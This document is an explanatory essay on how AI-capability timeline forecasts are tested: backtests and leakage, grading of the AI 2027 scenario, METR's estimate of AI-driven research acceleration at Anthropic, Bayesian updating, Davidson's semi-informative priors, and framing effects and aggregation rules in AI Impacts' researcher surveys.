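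A backtest shows which method would have worked in the past, so it favours methods suited to past conditions. Before 2024, fitting a line to the whole record was a sensible way to reduce noise, but after growth sped up, the same method underestimated growth. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt still judged progress to be only somewhat faster than before, because he had thought an 8-hour horizon possible by then and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 20 minutes.

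It takes time to tell a new trend from a lucky run of models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three measures, but a fourth had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. A method chosen by backtesting on programming benchmarks may therefore overestimate the pace of progress on other kinds of work.

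A test on past data does not measure forecasting skill if the forecaster already knows the answers. This problem, called leakage, is serious for language models because their training data may include reports of the events they are asked to predict. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that any fixed set of questions eventually suffers from leakage. Its test, FABench, generates questions for any past date the tester chooses, so the tester can keep picking dates later than the end of a model's training. The agent can search an archive and the live web, but only for material published before the chosen date.

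In tests with eight leading models, access to search improved every model's accuracy, and the best agents matched prediction markets. Without search, all eight were less accurate than the markets. But when a method is tested on past questions, search can also reveal the answers. Filtering results by date alone does not fully prevent this, because a page with an old date may have been edited recently.

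The people who design backtests also leak later information into them. Anyone designing a backtest in 2026 knows that reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and that growth then sped up. Even if they withhold the later data from the method, they still know which methods would have handled the change. Forward tests avoid this problem, which is why METR's single published trend is in some ways better evidence than dozens of backtested forecasts.

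### Testing a model of something new

Thomas Kwa wanted to backtest his eight-parameter model on data from before 2026, but concluded in his note for METR that this was probably not feasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

In his equations, automating 20% of research tasks speeds up software progress by only 5% when α, the exponent on labour, is at its middle value of 0.21. That is far too little to detect in noisy estimates of software progress. With almost no automation, the model only describes how human labour and computing power improve software. Older data could test that part of the model, including how quickly improvements get harder to find, but not how automation rises with capability.

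Kwa later suggested, as a partial test, that any model of automation should at least reproduce the change in uplift since the start of 2025. Lifland thought the data on uplift were too weak.

Better data became available in November 2026, though outsiders can't check most of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

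Putting that figure into Kwa's equation gives a rough version of his test:

| | Share of AI research tasks automated, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kwa's model, middle of his ranges | 54% |
| Kwa's model, fastest automation in his ranges | 78% |
| Needed for a 1.7-fold speedup, α of 0.21 | 92% |
| Needed for a 1.7-fold speedup, highest α in his ranges | 78% |

The model can match METR's central estimate only if several inputs are at the extremes of their ranges at once. That suggests automation is rising faster than Kwa assumed, or that each increase in automation helps more. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup as low as 1.3. If AI again accounts for 80% of that speedup, the model can match it with only 63% automation, which is well within its range. The uplift estimate is still too imprecise for this test to expose a bad model.

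### How much a backcast should count

AI 2027's backcast matched past time horizons poorly. titotal considered this a serious failure, because titotal wants a model to be supported by strong theory or a good match with past data.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project calls backcasts useful but gives them limited weight. Its main reasons are:

- The record is thin. It has few points and joins three sets of tasks with different properties.
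- The oldest points are the least reliable. METR's data give GPT-3 an 80% horizon of 2 seconds, which the group thinks should be essentially zero.
- Trends change. A forecaster who believes that growth recently sped up should expect a poor match when extending the new pace back several years.

Whether steady doubling or a superexponential curve fits better can depend on those old points. The AI 2027 model started with a 15-minute horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 57 months after GPT-3. If we ignore any speedup from AI research, steady doubling every 4.5 months implies a horizon of 0.14 seconds for GPT-3, while the superexponential curve with d = 0.9 implies about 4 seconds. The superexponential curve is clearly closer to METR's figure of 2 seconds, but steady doubling is closer if the true figure is near zero, as the group believes.

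The interpolation bug had made the exponential curve, which assumes steady doubling, seem to match the past fairly well and the superexponential curve seem to match it badly. Fixing the bug reversed this, making the superexponential backcast much better and the exponential one worse. The group admits that it "got lucky" with the superexponential match.

The group's third reason is stronger for steady doubling than for the superexponential curve. Extending a recent, faster pace implies that earlier progress was slower, so a poor backcast is no surprise. The superexponential curve is supposed to bend gradually, so a poor match with the past few years would be harder to excuse. Past uplift is a fairer test still, although nobody measured it well. The group accepts that backcasts matter more for uplift, since it did not claim any break in that trend.

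METR's later results give some support to discounting the distant past. A 7-month doubling time fits the record since 2019 much better than a 4.5-month one, but it did much worse in the forward test, where 4.5 months gives a horizon of 22 hours for November 2026. The comparison is loose because AI 2027's 4.5-month figure was for horizons at 80% success and METR's is for 50%. By December 2025, however, the AI 2027 forecasters had lengthened their median doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months, just before METR's measurements showed growth getting faster.

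## Testing forecasts of events that happen only once

The full automation of AI research will happen once or not at all, so nobody can count how often it happens when a model gives it a 30% chance. A single outcome can still be evidence for one model over another. How strong that evidence is depends on the probabilities that the two models gave the outcome:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (A's probability of the outcome ÷ B's probability of it)

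Suppose model A gives an event a 30% chance by some date and model B gives it 10%. If it happens by then, the evidence favours A by 3 to 1, and someone who began with equal confidence in both models would become 75% confident in A. If it doesn't, the evidence favours B by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, and the same person would become only 56% confident in B. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct model would take about 20 independent questions like this one if A is correct, and about 26 if B is.

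When an event fails to happen by a given date, the evidence between two forecasters is stronger if one of them was confident that it would. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave a little over 50%. If that month passes without one, the evidence will favour Lifland by almost 5 to 1. If none has appeared by November 2027, Kokotajlo's median date, the ratio will be only about 1.6 to 1.

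### Counting years of failure

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the 1950s, and their failures so far are also evidence. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for this situation, gives the chance of success on the next try after n straight failures as 1 ÷ (n + 2). If we count from 1956, when AI became a recognised field, there were 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for 2021.

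The rule has an absurd starting point, however. It gives researchers a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore uses a more general version with two adjustable numbers, the *first-trial probability* f and the number of *virtual successes* v:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/f + n/v)

The first-trial probability is the chance someone should have given before any research began. Virtual successes determine how slowly failures lower that chance. Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2 and v is 1. If v stays at 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

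m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. The chance of success at some point in the 16 years to 2036 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. Other starting points give:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 12% | 13% |
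| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The start date greatly affects the forecast under Laplace's rule but hardly affects it in the bottom rows. Failures don't change the estimate much until there are about 1/f of them, and 64 failures are few compared with 300 or 1,000. The forecasts in those rows therefore depend mostly on the first-trial probability, which forecasters have to choose by judgment or by analogy with other technologies.

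The record of failure can rule out some choices. Under Laplace's rule, 64 straight failures had a probability of 1 in 65, while a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 made them 82% likely, so the record favours 1 in 300 over Laplace's rule by more than 50 to 1. But it favours 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 300 by only 1.1 to 1, although their forecasts differ almost threefold.

The definition of a trial matters as well. Davidson also counts trials in researcher-years and in the computing power used to develop AI, both of which have grown quickly. If research effort doubles every ten years, the last 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 contain a fifth of the time but two thirds of the effort. Davidson settles on a chance of about 8% by 2036, but other plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%. He explains in the report, which Open Philanthropy published, that he sometimes adjusted the inputs when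 the resulting probability looked unreasonable, so they are not fully independent of the answer.

Epoch AI rated this model the best of those that ignore the details of AI progress. Its median date is after 2100, compared with 2052 for Biological Anchors. Ignoring those details makes the method hard to bias with a favourite theory of AI, but it also means a failure in 2026 counts the same as one in 1960, however close researchers came.

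### Grading AI 2027 on its early steps

A detailed forecast can be tested sooner. AI 2027 described each stage on the way to superintelligence, with numbers, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's. A score of 100% means that the two matched, and 50% means that real progress was half as fast. For example, in AI 2027, OpenAI's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. It actually reached $500 billion in about October, taking six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

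| Measure | Progress by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Far behind: 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 104% of the pace in a typical model run that matched the scenario |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion, against $18 billion |
| OpenAI's value | Well behind |
| Uplift from AI | Behind |
| Computing power | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

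Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace by combining the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so equal weighting gives that subject almost half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to use categories because they were less uncertain about computing power than about what AI companies would achieve with it.

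That is a sensible reason, but the choice has a large effect on the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the time since April 2025 to match each pace gives:

| Pace | This stage begins | This stage ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (by category) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% (mean of predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

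Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their own range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% after more data came in, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%.

Some of the grades depend on what the forecasters now think they should have predicted. Time horizons kept pace with a real run of the model, but advanced at only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph the team originally shared. Uplift got a poor grade mostly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of its starting value. When they wrote AI 2027, they hadn't seen a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project says uplift rose significantly during 2025, but only to about the level the team had originally estimated for the start of the year.

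A pace below 100% does not mean that the forecasters were too optimistic. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were later. In February 2026, the slower pace still implied full automation of coding by mid-2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's median of 2029 at the time and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

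### Whether early success supports the later steps

Suppose a forecast has two steps. The first has a 50% chance of happening, and the second has a 20% chance if the first happens, so the chance of both is 10%. Once the first step happens, the chance of both rises to 20%, but the estimated chance of the second step given the first is still 20%. Early success makes the whole forecast more likely to come true without necessarily supporting its most disputed step.

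AI 2027's most disputed claim is that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. None of its 2025 predictions tests this directly. Someone who expects AI to stall on work without checkable answers could have made the same predictions about coding scores and revenue, so those results favour neither view. Some of the predictions were also easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that the one about how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

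An early result is better evidence for a later step in a forecast when both depend on the same uncertain assumption. For instance, if automating research speeds up progress in the way AI 2027 describes, some of that speedup should be visible before automation is complete. Many rival models would get the size of this early speedup wrong, so predicting it correctly is evidence for a model, although whether the process continues would still need to be tested.

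A measure may be the wrong one for testing a forecast even if it is on pace with that forecast. METR's time horizons kept up with the AI 2027 scenario through 2025, but in Naam's comparison with AI use inside companies, the scenario's horizons at an 80% success rate are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

### METR's measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

By November 2026, forecasters had a more direct test of the early speedup. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

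Other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall estimate was about twice the old rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

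METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its guess of 80% for AI's share applies to the current acceleration, and other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

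In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. But the scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration hard to deny.

### How the forecasters used the new estimate

The 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI on 10 November follows roughly from METR's two main figures. If overall progress doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, the acceleration due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8. Splitting the acceleration into factors that multiply gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Replacing the doubling with METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives about 1.2, and replacing it with the upper figure of 3 gives between 2.4 and 2.6.

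Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, which was less than three months old and the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. According to Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's result, Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If an event happens, a model that gave it a 40% chance is favored by a factor of 10 over one that gave it 4%. But the forecasters had observed METR's estimate of the acceleration, not the acceleration itself. Suppose METR was three times as likely to report such a figure if the true acceleration was at least 1.7 as it was if the acceleration was lower. A 4% chance should then rise to only 11%. For it to reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely. A reader who trusts METR's judgment of the redacted evidence may think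 the ratio is that high, but the published interval alone does not establish it.

Lifland and colleagues kept the existing AI Futures Model and filtered its runs:

1. Draw the inputs at random from the same ranges as before.
2. Run the model and record how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026.
3. Discard the run unless the speedup matches the figure derived from METR's report.
4. Use the remaining runs to forecast the later milestones.

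The filter updates every input at once. If high values of two inputs together produce a 1.7-fold speedup, the filter keeps that combination, which changing one input by hand would miss. The forecasters also made several simpler extrapolations. Their main target was the superhuman AI researcher, the second milestone in the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 (median) |
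| Research taste rising at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of software progress | Some time in 2027 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further speedup from automation. The runs that pass the filter also tend to have unusually good AI researchers already. In the median run, AI matched a typical human researcher's taste in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because many of the runs that had passed the original filter reached 1.7 by growing faster than the new requirement allows.

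All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group says METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

The filtered result is much less reliable than the model's usual result. If fewer than 4% of 10,000 runs reach the required speedup, fewer than 400 remain. For distributions of equal width, this makes the standard error of the median at least five times as large. More runs would reduce that error, but the runs that pass the filter would still come from the edges of the input ranges. The new date therefore depends on how the model behaves for combinations of inputs that the forecasters thought unlikely.

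Filtering also leaves the equations unchanged. If the model underestimates how much a given amount of automation speeds up research, the filter will select runs with too much automation, which offsets the error. Those runs could match November perfectly and still give the wrong dates for later events.

### Why one result could not identify the mistake

Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the failed forecast, including different inputs and different equations, but could not reach a strong conclusion. They had one main number to explain, from METR's report, and many combinations of assumptions can produce it.

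In Kwa's simpler model, either 92% or 78% automation can produce a 1.7-fold speedup, depending on how much labour affects progress. At 99% automation, the speedup is 2.6-fold in the first version and 5-fold in the second. Measuring the speedup today can't distinguish the two versions, but independent data on how many tasks AI is doing could.

The mistake may also be in the estimate of AI's contribution. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not more compute for experiments. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that experiment compute growing at twice its usual trend would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold with no change in AI uplift. On a multiplicative scale, that is 31% of a doubling, more than the 20% that METR's guess leaves for everything except AI. Tadepalli expects experiment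 compute to be roughly as important as uplift.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power, so AI may have caused the increase in experiments. Someone could reasonably count the resulting progress as AI's contribution, but a model that attributes it all to faster research labour would overestimate how productive AI has made the researchers.

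Staff reports provide another check, though they disagree. Cotra estimates how much labour would have to speed up for overall progress to double. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to speed up by about 2.5 to 3 times. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be roughly the square of the speedup in software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for software, which gives 4 to 9 for labour, and raises the result to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speedup.

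Tadepalli finds such figures implausible. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of staff, making everyone even 7 times faster is worth having 49 times as many people, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI. By the same formula, that implies a speedup of only 1.3 times, which would accelerate overall progress by 10 to 12%.

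OpenAI's question probably understates total uplift, because it compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. The Anthropic polls may overstate it, since people tend to remember the tasks on which AI helped most. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. If true uplift is near the OpenAI figure, the August model did not fail, and the forecasters replaced it because of an attribution error. If it is near Cotra's figure, the August model was far too slow.

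Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step after the one METR measured. Many people who expect superintelligence to take decades agree that AI may soon automate AI research, but they think AI will then lack data or experience in other kinds of work. METR's report does not bear on that disagreement, so in the two-step example it could raise the first probability close to 100% and leave the second at 20%.

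### Forecasts that assume nobody intervenes

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies slow AI development in early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong. It is also unclear what counts as a substantial slowdown. A six-month pause by every leading company clearly would, but a voluntary delay by one company, or a law that makes training runs more expensive, might not.

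Scoring the forecast only in cases without a slowdown does not fully solve the problem, because a slowdown is more likely when AI looks dangerous. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. Without intervention, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027 in 60 of them. Governments intervene in time in 30 of those 60, and in 4 of the other 40. Among the 66 futures with no intervention, the AI arrives in only 30, or 45%. A forecaster who correctly gave a 60% chance of arrival if nobody intervened would look overconfident when scored only on those 66 futures.

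Forecasters can make the condition easier to judge by listing in advance which actions would count as a slowdown and giving a separate probability that one will happen. They can also give an unconditional forecast, which in the example is 30% if any such action would prevent the AI from arriving in 2027. A forecaster who publishes all three numbers risks being wrong about politics as well as technology, but someone can eventually check the unconditional forecast.

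A forecast can also change the outcome. AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy, but it is also meant to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". The November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If it persuades people, its date for a superhuman AI researcher will probably be wrong. Forecasts of rapid progress could instead bring the date forward by attracting investment or convincing a company that it must move faster than its rivals.

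Suppose that the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every 10 points in a published forecast lowers the chance by 5 points because people act on it:

actual chance = 60% − 0.5 × published forecast

Publishing a forecast of 60% lowers the event's chance to 30%, so the forecast is too high as soon as people believe it. Only a forecast of 40% remains accurate after publication. To find that number, the forecaster has to predict how readers will react, which may be harder than predicting AI progress.

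METR's measurement could have a similar effect. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, defined partly as twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic said it might do so imminently. If crossing the threshold changes how Anthropic develops AI, the estimate that led forecasters to expect AI sooner could also help delay it. Predictions that come due within weeks, such as the next few scores on the capabilities index, are easier to test because they leave people much less time to react.

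## How repeatable expert and crowd judgement is

Many forecasts of AI are people's answers to a question, so they have no code to re-run. Researchers can approximate a reproducibility test by asking a similar group the same question again, and a robustness test by rewording the question in a way that shouldn't matter. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, does both in its surveys of AI researchers. It asked almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and it gives randomly chosen groups different versions of some of them.

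### How the surveys work

Grace, Stewart and colleagues describe the 2023 survey, which was the largest, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They emailed everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. To keep the survey short, they gave each person a random selection of the questions.

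Two of the questions concern human-level AI. One, with 1,714 usable answers, is about when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, with 774 answers, is about when they will be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Respondents to both were told to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt, and to exclude work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job.

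Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can differ from the median of the respondents' individual 50% years.

A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Those who did respond expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If they were 40% of respondents, they would be about 48% of the people contacted, and correcting for this would make the forecast about a year earlier, a much smaller effect than that of changes in question wording.

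### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is to be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for most milestones). Someone with a settled view should give the same forecast either way.

The raw answers are in the reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median answers for machines that can do every task were:

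| What respondents had to supply | Median answers |
|---|---|
| A number of years | 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 |
| A probability | 10% chance in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |

People who supplied years gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while people who supplied probabilities gave 30%. After the curve fitting and averaging, the median was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Because people were randomly assigned, the two groups are very unlikely to have held such different views.

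The same thing happens with narrower milestones. The median respondent who gave probabilities put a 50% chance on retail sales work being automated by 2043. Among respondents who gave years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This produces a median of 2047, whereas using only one version would have given about 2040 or about 2057. Adamczewski says it may be better to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" than to say that experts disagree. Many respondents may not have had a date in mind before they took the survey.

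Estimates of unfamiliar probabilities seem even easier to influence. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the form of the question, and were much lower when it included example odds for rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

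### Every task, or every occupation

The 2023 survey's median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task better than people, but 2116 for machines doing every occupation, 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, or can be seen as one complex task, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

The gap is also clear in the raw answers. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation.

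Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may make them more cautious.
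- People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may answer about adoption despite the instructions.

Sarma and colleagues make the last mistake in a report that language models drafted and researchers checked. They describe the occupations estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's wording requires only capability. AI Impacts could test the explanation about hard cases by showing the list of occupations to a random half of the respondents to the tasks question. If that half gave dates decades later than the other half, the list would account for much of the gap.

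Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those reported only the date for tasks, and one reported the dates for both tasks and occupations.

### What moved between surveys

The wording of the main questions barely changed between surveys, so the results can be compared over time:

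| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast for tasks hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the shift. AI Impacts had previously surveyed authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, but in the 2023 survey, respondents from those conferences had much the same opinions as everyone else.

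The most obvious explanation for the shorter forecasts is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. Framing is less of a problem for this comparison, because AI Impacts used both versions of the question each time. As with METR's time horizons, an error that affects every measurement similarly distorts the level more than the change. In 2023, even the version of the question that produced later forecasts gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37.

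The news seems to have affected distant forecasts more than near ones. For 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

The dates for occupations are less stable. Between 2016 and 2022 they moved 26 years later, while the date for tasks moved a year earlier. Only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of this is probably chance. But Grace and colleagues tested the 48-year shift in 2023 among the people who supplied years and found that a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005).

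The size of the shift is still misleading, because the averaged curve for occupations is so flat that a modest change of opinion can move the median date a long way. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the curve reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. It rises by about half a percentage point a year before the median and by about 0.04 points a year after it. If the curve flattens steadily, adding five points to everyone's probabilities would bring the median forward by at least ten years, and subtracting five could delay it by up to 120 years.

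AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle ends with "sooner than we thought", but not every forecast clearly moved earlier. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the survey's median date for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem as about 2054. The 2023 survey had put it 27 years away, in about 2050. The two figures may come from different ways of combining the answers, so the difference may not reflect a change in researchers' views. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

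Some median answers have not changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of machines mastering every task, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Rounding partly explains this exact agreement, because when most people answer in multiples of ten, opinions can shift quite a lot before the median changes.

### What counts as general AI

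Rewording a definition can make the results of successive surveys impossible to compare. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) mentions a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and others that changed many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI. A difference between the 2016 and 2019 results could therefore reflect the new wording or a change in opinion.

Public forecasting sites need even more precise definitions, because someone has to decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions about "weak" and "strong" general AI. Each question has its own *resolution criteria*, the conditions that decide the outcome, and some of these criteria include robotics.

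The same person can reasonably give very different forecasts for two such questions on the same day. Suppose a weaker definition requires an AI to pass three computer-based tests, and a stronger one adds a robotics test. A forecaster gives each computer-based test an 80% chance by 2030 and the robotics test 40%:

| | Weaker definition | Stronger definition |
|---|---|---|
| If the tests are independent | 51% | 20% |
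| If passing a harder test always means passing the easier ones | 80% | 40% |

The two forecasts differ by 31 or 40 percentage points, although the forecaster's view of AI is the same in both columns. The table also shows that two people who agree about each individual test can still give 51% and 80% for the weaker definition, because they disagree about whether an AI that passes one test will tend to pass the others.

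According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on questions of this kind fell from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. The definition therefore affects the forecast date more than the direction of the change. They also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

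### Turning many answers into one

A group forecast also depends on the rule for combining its members' answers. Suppose five people give the chance of a milestone by 2040 as 1%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 95%. Three common rules are the mean, the median and the *geometric mean of odds*. The last is calculated by converting each probability p into odds of p ÷ (1 − p), taking the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and converting the result back into a probability.

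| Lowest of the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| 0% | 34% | 10% | 0% |

The same set of answers can produce a group forecast of 10%, 22% or 34%, depending on how they are combined. The mean hardly changes if a sceptic answers 0.01% instead of 1%, though the probability is a hundred times lower. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to that difference, which is sensible if the sceptic has good reasons and harmful if they are overconfident. It also falls to 0% if even one person answers 0%.

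For this last reason, Adamczewski could not use it on the survey, where many people answered 0% or 100%. Replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones avoids the problem, but the result depends heavily on the cutoff. On these data, raising every answer below about 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90% gives a geometric mean of odds roughly equal to the ordinary mean of the original answers. This ignores a lot of information, especially as AI Impacts asks for 10% and 90% dates.

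Averaging dates works even worse because some respondents think full automation will never happen, and AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. Among people who gave years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very low confidence that it is an improvement, and combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight:

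| Questions and rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

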